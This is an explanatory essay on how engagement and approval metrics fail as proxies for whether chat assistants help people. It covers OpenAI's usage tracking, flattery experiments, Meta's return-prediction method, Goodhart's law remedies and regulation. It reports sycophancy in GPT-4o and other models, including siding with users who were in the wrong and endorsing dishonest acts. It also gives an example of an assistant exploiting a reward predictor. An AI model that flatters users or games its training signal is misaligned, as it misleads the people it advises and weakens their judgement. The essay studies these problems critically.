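### Counting who comes back

In early 2023, OpenAI hired a measurement company to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told the Times that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the product team was using the share of people who returned daily or weekly as one of the main measures of its work.

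OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) rejects the usual engagement metrics. The company says its goal "isn't to hold your attention" and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, saying this shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

Monthly return visits are fair evidence that an assistant is helpful, since someone who comes back every month with a tax question or a broken script has presumably found the earlier answers useful. Daily visits are weaker evidence, and the April update is the obvious counterexample because it scored well on that measure.

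Two months after the statement, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and declared a "Code Orange". He wrote that GPT-5, a newer and less flattering default model, wasn't connecting with users. The accompanying memo's goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. OpenAI had also aimed for a billion weekly users by then but missed that target, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

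In December, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal story excerpted on Magzter. The story describes this as a return to the kind of training data that had made GPT-4o so sycophantic, and says OpenAI believed it had dealt with the worst effects. Another passage in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, quoted by ziyunli, says that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning.

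OpenAI had some early evidence that heavy use could be a bad sign. With researchers at MIT, it followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This makes time with the product a poor measure of benefit, though it doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, since lonely or troubled people may chat more. The safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. As Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, some colleagues thought the study too small and loosely designed, and OpenAI added the reminders only months later, after reports of serious harm.

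The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Reporters can't work out a rate from cases like these, and some of the people might have fallen ill anyway. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but did not say that ChatGPT was the cause. That would be about 560,000 people, but only seven in every 10,000 users, so an update that made things much worse for this group could still raise the average rating in a trial.

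### How flattery affects an apology

About 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations ask for life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other personal problems, according to an internal OpenAI document described in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026). *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how flattery affects people who ask for this kind of help.

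They began by measuring how common it was in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. One of their sources was a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The team took 2,000 posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Several of these models are now old, so the percentages probably don't describe current assistants very well.

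The experiments should last longer. In two of them, American participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four conflicts. They then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an approving or disapproving assistant for eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of approval, in points on a seven-point scale:

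| Experiment | Feels in the right | Willing to make amends | Rated quality of reply | Would ask again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, adviser labelled human or AI (801) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict (800) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

The two columns on the right resemble the ratings and return visits that a company collects. Both went up while people became less willing to apologise. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approval.

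A neutral tone did not weaken the effect on people's judgement. People rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Many described the approving assistant as "objective" or "fair", possibly because it mentioned the other person and that person's point of view much less often.

The experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones and had no group that received neutral advice or none at all, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from disapproving replies that made people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been, and the results don't show how much worse off a flattered person is than someone who never asked for advice. In the live chats, nobody heard the other side, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Most of the outcomes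 measured were intentions, reported straight after one conversation.

Even so, Cheng and colleagues have good evidence that if two versions of an assistant differ only in how readily they take the user's side, the one that does so more will get higher ratings, whether or not the user is right. Of their claims, this one matters most to a developer.

### Predicting who will return within six hours

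For a company that wants to raise engagement, the surest way to find out whether a new version of its assistant brings people back is a randomised trial on users. At Meta, each trial takes seven days and uses up part of a limited supply of traffic. Developers produce far more candidate versions than they can test, since every tweak to the assistant's instructions and every saved stage of training is a candidate. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method developed at Meta for estimating a trial's result before any user sees the new version.

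The method has four steps:

1. Take logged conversations and record whether the user started a new session within six hours of the old one ending.
2. Train a language model to predict this from the conversation and the assistant's reply.
3. Take 4,832 past conversations, cut each one at a point where the next reply matters a lot, and have the candidate write that reply. Average the predicted chance of return and compare it with the current version's average.
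4. Combine this difference with three other facts known in advance, including whether the candidate is a more or less capable model than the current one, to predict the change in engagement over a week.

Meta then tested the predictions against 113 later comparisons from eight trials. The full method made 75 firm predictions, of which 58 were right. The other 17 concerned changes too small for the trials to detect, and none pointed in the wrong direction. The method predicted 85 per cent of the changes the trials detected.

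The predictor from step 2 did much worse by itself:

| Candidate and current version | Method | Firm predictions | Right | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different levels of capability | Return predictor alone | 32 | 1 | 31 |
| | Full method | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| Same level | Return predictor alone | 40 | 23 | 0 |
| | Full method | 42 | 25 | 0 |

When the two models differed in capability, the return predictor almost always got the direction wrong. People's reasons for coming back the same evening may differ from their reasons for staying over a week, or an unfamiliar model's style may have skewed the predictions. The full method corrected this mainly because it used information about which model was more capable. But Meta mostly uses the method to compare equally capable versions, where it does only slightly better than the predictor alone, and that difference could be due to chance.

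Li, Nath and colleagues begin a section on ethics with the sentence "The optimization target is not user welfare." They explain that the six-hour measure counts people the same way whether they return because the assistant helped or because it didn't. Someone whose boiler is showing an error code may not need the assistant again that night if it gives the right instructions at 6 p.m., but if the instructions are wrong, they will be back at 6:20 and their return will be logged as a success.

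For this reason, they say that the method should be used only to choose which candidates get a trial, and that people should decide whether to launch. That restraint helps, because picking the best few of 30 candidates puts much less pressure on a proxy than training an assistant to raise it. But the trial also measures engagement, so a version that helps people without bringing them back could fail at both stages. Reviewers would have to notice its merits some other way, much as OpenAI's testers noticed a fault that didn't show up in the metrics.

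### Impulses and considered wishes

Companies have good reasons to look at behaviour instead of asking people what they want. Few users answer surveys, and those who do may be unusual. People also describe the person they would like to be. Someone may sincerely tell a researcher that they want an assistant to challenge them, and then stop using one that does. Self-reports can be badly wrong even about facts. The programmers in METR's study, for example, wrongly thought AI had made them faster. Return visits can also expose faults that raters miss. If an assistant writes code that looks fine but breaks a week later, programmers will eventually go elsewhere. Companies also have reason to track return visits because an assistant, like a language app, can't help people who have stopped using it.

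In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan question whether what people do shows what they want. They imagine a platform that aims only to make its users happy but can see only their behaviour. In their model, each user has an impulsive side, which takes the next item if it is tempting, and a considered side, which otherwise decides whether to stay, given what else the user could be doing.

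A much simplified version, with invented numbers, fits a chat assistant. A user opens it with a question, and the answer is worth 10 to them. After that they would rather do something else, and each further exchange costs them 2. But each reply may end with a hook, such as an offer to explore the topic further, that tempts them to continue:

| Chance that a reply tempts the user to go on | Average number of extra exchanges | Net value of the visit |
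|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 8 |
| 75% | 3 | 4 |
| 80% | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | −8 |

From the second row to the third, the number of extra exchanges rises by a third and the value of the visit to the user halves. In the last row, a user who thinks it over will stop opening the assistant. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan derive the same pattern in their fuller model, where engagement climbs steadily until people suddenly quit. But in their model, if the company makes the answer itself more valuable, people come more often and are better off. Usage figures alone don't show which kind of improvement the company has made.

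This gives some support to OpenAI's preference for return visits over time spent. If the considered side decides whether to open the assistant, a return shows that the last visit had some value, but not how much, since users in the first three rows would all come back. If impulse or loneliness also prompts people to open the app, a return doesn't show even that. A return after six hours seems more likely to be impulsive than a return after a month.

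The usual conclusion is that companies should find out what people want on reflection, and some researchers propose training assistants on measures of well-being. Flattery makes this harder than it is in the model of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, who assume that a user's considered side knows what is good for the user. Participants in the flattery experiments had time to think as they rated the replies on a questionnaire, and they still gave higher marks to the assistant that had told them what they wanted to hear.

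The same difficulty arose when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, over the protests of people who found its successor cold. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, about 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate. The number was probably higher, since Fortune assumed 100 million daily users and the Times had reported hundreds of millions. These people deliberately picked an older model over a newer one day after day, so impulse doesn't explain their loyalty well. GPT-4o may have helped them in a way that OpenAI's tests didn't measure, or it may have agreed with them so often that they could no longer tell whether it was helping. Their ratings and return visits would look the same in both cases.

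## Remedies and how well they have worked

Doctors in the 1980s, like the makers of chat assistants, relied on a measure that couldn't show whether they were helping people. A trial determined whether they were by counting deaths.

### Choosing a better proxy

People who have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress these beats, assuming that this would reduce deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that assumption by randomly giving either the drug or a placebo to patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. In 1991, Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

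A *surrogate endpoint*, such as the number of extra beats, is medicine's name for a proxy that stands in for an outcome patients care about. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when a trial can safely use one. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the true outcome, the two must be related, and the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. In symbols, with *T* for the true outcome, *S* for the surrogate and *Z* for the treatment, the last condition is

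P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

Once we know the surrogate's value for someone, knowing which treatment they had should not help us predict their outcome any better. The heart drugs failed this condition because they also did harm that the count of extra beats didn't measure. A language app's new streak feature would fail it if people practised on more days but learned less each day.

The condition is hard to check because doing so requires a trial that measures the true outcome, which the surrogate was meant to make unnecessary. A surrogate that works for one drug also may not work for another. People with the same surrogate score may also differ in other ways. For example, someone who practises for 20 days without a streak feature is probably keener than someone who needed the feature to practise that long.

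Software companies can check their proxies more easily, because they run so many experiments. In a *long-term holdout*, a company keeps a small random group of users on the old version for months after everyone else gets the new one. Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang (2015) describe similar experiments at Google, which gave groups of users different ads for weeks and then showed everyone the same ads. People who had seen too many poor ads had learned to ignore ads, an effect that a short test of revenue would have missed. Google used the findings to halve the number of ads in its mobile search.

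A short test can sometimes stand in for a longer one. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) cites a study of 200 Netflix experiments in which 95 per cent of predictions from the first 14 days were consistent with the results after 63 days. But only 79 per cent of the launches that the predictions favoured were right according to the 63-day results. Even 63 days is a short time to judge whether a product is good for someone.

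Averages can also hide groups of users for whom a proxy fails. More watch time may mean that new users will stay but that heavy users are growing tired of a service. PROXIMA is a method for finding such groups, and it gives each proxy a score:

0.6*C* + 0.2*D* + 0.2(1 − *F*)

*C* is the correlation between the proxy's effects and the long-term effects across past experiments, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *D* is the share of experiments in which both moved in the same direction. *F* is the share of user groups that are "fragile", meaning the proxy moved one way in the group while the long-term outcome for all users moved the other way.

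Amudala tried this on 80 simulated experiments built from public data on advertising and short videos. The best proxies led to the right launch decision 98.4 per cent of the time, on average across the two datasets. But 79 of the 80 changes were worth launching and the proxies approved all 80, so launching everything would have done equally well. Choosing the proxy by correlation alone also led to the same decisions.

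The definition of fragility is also flawed, because it compares a group's proxy with the average outcome for all users. Suppose a new league table helps beginners enough to raise average learning, but experienced users spend more time in the app and learn less. Time in the app is misleading for the experienced users, yet PROXIMA wouldn't flag them, because their time rose and so did average learning across all users. It would flag them if they had spent less time and learned less, even though the proxy would then have been accurate for them. Amudala chose this definition because a company usually makes one launch decision for all users. But to find the groups for which a proxy is misleading, a company should compare each group's proxy with that group's own outcome.

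None of these checks supplies a better proxy when the current one fails. In *Goodhart's Law isn't as useful as you might think*, an essay from the business site Commoncog, Chin similarly complains that the law describes a problem without showing how to solve it. Chin prefers a narrower version, in which people under pressure to hit a number can improve the system, distort the system or distort the data. They can improve the system only if they know how it works.

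Goodhart's law warns that a metric can fail as a target, but it doesn't show which metric to use instead. Amazon tried several when it wanted to improve its range of products. According to Colin Bryar and Bill Carr, two former executives, the company first counted new product pages, and teams responded by adding products that few people wanted. It then counted how often customers viewed the pages, later the share of views in which the product was in stock, and finally the share in which it was in stock and ready for two-day delivery.

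Chin is right about the slogan, but the method works only if a company can check whether better metrics lead to better results. Amazon could see within weeks whether improving a metric brought more sales, whereas a language app has to arrange a speaking test to find out whether its users have learned more. One reader of *Goodhart's Law Isn't as Useful as You Might Think* replied on Commoncog's forum that every metric eventually stops informing decisions, so companies should review and replace their metrics on a regular schedule.

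### Making each number matter less

A company can also leave the proxy unchanged and reduce the pressure on it. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) collects ways to do this, starting with using several measures at once. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science, art and physical education don't count. Adding even a crude measure, such as hours of art lessons, gives the school a reason to keep teaching art.

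Adding variables to a proxy can narrow the gap between it and the goal, though a common objection is that this only moves the gap, since people will neglect whatever is still missing. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content feed, maximising a proxy with two of the four features gave a total utility of 14.1 out of a possible 20. Adding content diversity as a third feature raised the total to 17.3, but community well-being still fell to zero. The higher total is little comfort if well-being matters much more than the other three features. Manheim adds that a complicated mixture of measures makes it harder for people to know what to aim for, and harder for designers to foresee how people will game it.

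A *guardrail metric* is a second measure that a company watches for harm while it tries to raise the main one. A team might launch a new reminder only if users take more lessons and their scores on a vocabulary quiz do not fall. Noise in the second measure can hide small harms. If the quiz can detect only falls of 1 per cent or more, a change that lowers scores by 0.3 per cent will usually pass, and fifty such changes would lower them by about 14 per cent. Comparing users with a long-term holdout group, which received none of the fifty changes, would reveal the total fall.

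People can't easily game a measure they don't know about, so Manheim also considers keeping it secret. Secrecy tends to wear off as people see who gets rewarded, and it works best for something used once, like a new exam paper. Choosing the measure at random works for longer. Suppose a bonus is worth 5 to an employee, honest work costs 4 and raises all four of a company's measures, and faking any single measure costs 2. If the employee knows which measure decides the bonus, faking it gains them 3, while honest work gains them 1. If the company draws the measure at random at the end of the year, faking one earns the bonus only a quarter of the time, for an average loss of 0.75, and honest work still gains 1. Employees may reasonably think it unfair for their pay to depend on a draw, and the method fails if honest work doesn't raise all the measures.

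Managers can similarly choose part of the formula at the end of the year, which lets them ignore a measure that people have obviously gamed. To limit favouritism, Manheim suggests fixing most of the formula in advance and having someone who isn't directly involved choose the rest. The feedback still comes late, and the choice may look like managers justifying a decision they had already made.

Keeping a metric's formula secret or varying its weights at random works much less well on algorithms than on people. A system in training is scored over and over, so it learns what raises the score even if nobody tells it the formula. If the weights vary at random, it learns to do well on average. Developers can still use secrecy by holding back a test that they never train the model on, but even that test loses its value if they keep choosing whichever version passes.

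Human judgement is harder to game than a count, so Shopify looked at what its heaviest AI users were building. But judgement is slow, and Manheim notes that people rated by their colleagues may put effort into pleasing them.

Managers who mistake a measure for the goal need a different remedy, because the problem is what they believe. In a follow-up to their first surrogation study, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found that managers who helped choose the strategy were less prone to surrogation than managers who were given one. This is probably because it is hard to forget what a survey score is for after arguing about which strategy it should measure. Loosening the link between pay and the measure, as their first study suggests, is only a partial fix. These were short experiments with hypothetical companies. A firm with 10,000 staff can't have all of them choose the strategy, and taking part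 wouldn't stop someone who fakes numbers to keep a job.

The simplest way to reduce the pressure on a metric is to stop trying to improve it once it reaches a set level. A bonus for reaching a target gives staff no reason to go past it, and a weekly fitness goal gives users no reason to do more that week once they have met it. But Manheim warns that a limit can become a target. When regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, airlines started scheduling crews as close to the cap as they could.

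Stopping AI training early works if developers know when to stop. Jacek Karwowski and colleagues (2023) worked out a rule for simple simulated environments that halts training as soon as continuing could lower the true reward, given a limit on how far the proxy can differ from it. The rule gives up some improvement for safety. Its main weakness is that someone has to supply the limit, and nobody knows how far thumbs-up ratings can differ from the quality of advice about, for example, a marriage.

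### Measuring the outcome itself

Another response is to measure the outcome people want. The blog post *goodhart as epistemologist* says that the phrase "teaching to the test" gets the problem backwards, because the fault lies in a test that doesn't measure the outcomes you want. If a driving test requires people to drive safely in traffic, teaching to it means teaching them to drive safely. A related post, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, argues that Goodhart's law applies only to intermediate measures. A count of smallpox cases can still be wrong, but that is a counting error and not an instance of Goodhart's law.

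For an assistant that gives personal advice, the outcome is how the user's life goes afterwards. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies should offer at least one mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose whether to use this mode and which role the assistant plays: a concierge that does as they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would give its reasons when it disagreed, and users could overrule it.

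One example is someone who keeps asking an AI whether a romantic interest likes them. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be correct, but if the AI repeats it for weeks, it can stop the person from facing the facts. A rater who sees one answer at a time won't mark it down.

Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal that could detect this problem. The one that needs the fewest resources scores each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as prompting the user to consider another person's view. The one that needs the most compares whole conversations by how people felt about them later. The third, in between, uses a model to predict the eventual outcome partway through a conversation, so the assistant gets feedback at every turn instead of once a month.

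Invented numbers show how such predictions can help. Suppose a model gives the user a 40 per cent chance of being glad of the advice a month later. The assistant earns points when a reply raises this prediction, and the company corrects the score when it learns what happened:

| Reply | New prediction | Points for the reply | What the user says a month later | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
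| Comforting | 70% | +30 | Regrets it (0) | −70 | −40 |
| Honest question | 55% | +15 | Glad of it (100) | +45 | +60 |

The total is always the real outcome minus the starting prediction, so the predictor's mistakes cancel out. But if the company skips the follow-up because it is slow and expensive, the predictor becomes another reward model for the assistant to exploit, and the comforting reply scores 30 points to the other reply's 15.

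Researchers have already measured how chatbots affect well-being, which is the better reply to the objection that doing so is infeasible. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which British adults discussed personal problems with a chatbot. Most followed its advice, but weeks later they were no better off than people who had chatted about their hobbies. Anderson and colleagues answer the objection differently. They accept that measuring well-being is difficult, but reply that companies already train on engagement and approval, which also affect people's lives and which nobody audits. That is a fair point about priorities, though it doesn't make well-being any easier to measure.

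The sample size needed for testing is also manageable. To detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in life satisfaction between two versions of an assistant, a company would need about 6,300 people in each group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. It could randomise among people who ask for the new mode. Training an assistant on follow-up surveys is much harder, because one conversation affects a person's life so little that each answer would be mostly noise.

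Privacy is a more serious worry, since a company that follows up on people's marriages will hold very sensitive data. Anderson and colleagues propose collecting as little as possible, and only from people who agree. This protects users, but those who agree may not be typical of users, and people an assistant has badly misled may be the least likely to answer.

They answer the concern about paternalism by pointing to users' freedom to choose the mode, leave it and overrule it. They admit this answer is incomplete, because defaults and labels can steer people. A coach that someone has asked for seems much less troubling than a default assistant that has learned to please them without their knowledge.

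The hardest problem is that well-being questionnaires are also proxies. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery made people surer that they were in the right. A month later, such a person might report no regret about not making an apology they owed. Anderson and colleagues want training to account for harm to other people, but a survey of users would miss the person who was owed the apology. They propose a well-being mode but did not build or test one.

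### Leaving some of the work to the user

Designers can also preserve the thinking that a tool might otherwise replace. In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024), Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research argued that assistants should sometimes question a user's reasoning as well as complete the task. In a survey of 319 office workers by Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University (2025), people who trusted AI more with a task reported thinking less critically about it. These were self-reports, and people may sensibly check less when the tool is reliable.

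Sarkar's group also tried adding "provocations", short notes on the weaknesses of an AI suggestion and alternatives to it. In a study of 24 people using AI to draw up shortlists, the notes prompted some of them to question the suggestions. A study that small can show that the idea is worth pursuing, but not whether people would still read the notes after a month.

The better evidence comes from Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021). They asked 199 people to pick ingredient swaps that would cut the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation. Others had to decide for themselves before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or click to ask for it. These small obstacles reduced people's acceptance of wrong suggestions much more than explanations alone did, but people still accepted some.

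Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company that chose a design by user ratings would remove the obstacles. Students in the Harvard physics experiment similarly preferred the lecture that taught them less. The obstacles were also most helpful to people who already enjoy thinking hard, so, like study modes, they may give the least help to the people who need it most.

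Friction also takes up users' time. A 30-second wait on each of 100 requests would take 50 minutes out of a working day, which is unreasonable for someone reformatting a spreadsheet. Friction makes sense when a mistake would be serious or the user is trying to learn. For Colin's library memo, one question about which groups the closure would affect might have been enough.

Letting people set their own goal is a gentler way to involve them, and they may prefer it. Mitesh Patel and colleagues (2021) gave step trackers to 500 American adults at raised risk of heart disease and put most of them in a game with points and levels. Some players chose their own step goal and others were assigned one, and they pursued it either immediately or gradually. Only those who chose their own goal and pursued it immediately walked significantly more than the control group, by about 1,400 steps a day. The result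 only covers steps, but it suggests that a company can give users a say without doing worse on its proxy. Choosing the goal may also partly protect users against value capture, since they have had to ask what the number is for.

### Regulation

Companies have little reason to adopt remedies that lower their usage figures if competitors don't, which is an argument for requiring all of them to do so. The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on it, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover for some cross-border breaches.

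Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI. It mainly requires that users be able to turn them off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports that the Commission considered having these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Of the respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent favoured letting users opt in.

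Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears a repeat of cookie banners, with endless settings that annoy everyone while protecting few people. This worry is reasonable because most people never change a default. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the act would at least forbid designs that undermine its own rules. A company would therefore take a risk by hiding the switch three menus deep. The paper also notes that the act counts continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. Consumer law could then cover a trick that keeps someone scrolling, even if they never buy anything.

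ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, objects that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction and is confusing addiction with engagement. By that standard, it says, books and television might be addictive too. The point about evidence is good, and "excessive" use is hard to define. But an off switch is justified even if the features aren't addictive, because a Duolingo user can reasonably want the lessons without the streak.

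In September, the Commission proposed a stricter law to protect children, the EU KIDS Act. It would require providers of AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026) asks in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* how a provider could test for a harm that may take months to appear. Without a good test, companies will probably measure something easier, such as hours of use, and regulators will then be relying on a proxy for dependency.

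Twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by 1 September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Most of the rules concern telling users that they are talking to a machine, protecting minors and responding to a crisis.

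California's law does little to limit how companies keep users engaged. Companies must recommend a break every three hours to users they know are minors, but Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that the law has no strong ban on manipulative ways of keeping people engaged. Washington and Oregon go further. Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* requires reasonable measures against techniques that make a chatbot start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. An earlier version, *HB 2225*, listed prompts to return for emotional support and some kinds of excessive praise. Optimising a chatbot for return visits and approval ratings rewards similar behaviour.

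The legal definitions can cover too many products or too few. IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that Washington's law could cover an ordinary shop's chatbot if it remembers customers and is meant to build loyalty. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their main products.

A federal bill introduced in July 2026 shows how hard it is to base such rules on product features. The Addictive Design Act would penalise companies that let minors use chatbots with features it calls addictive, including typing bubbles, avatars, memory of past conversations and conversations of more than two hours (IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026)). The memory criterion would apply to a tutoring chatbot that keeps track of a child's mistakes with fractions, and a chatbot could flatter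 a lonely teenager for almost two hours without exceeding the time limit.

All these rules target engagement driven by streaks, endless feeds and emotional attachment. They would do little about a 10,000-step target that is higher than most people need, or homework that a chatbot has done correctly. The Digital Fairness Act is a consumer law, so it also would not cover an employer's leaderboard of AI use. Training an assistant on thumbs-up ratings is a borderline case. The act would ban interfaces likely to manipulate consumers, but a regulator would have to show that the assistant's praise was manipulative even though most of the people it praised had said they liked it.
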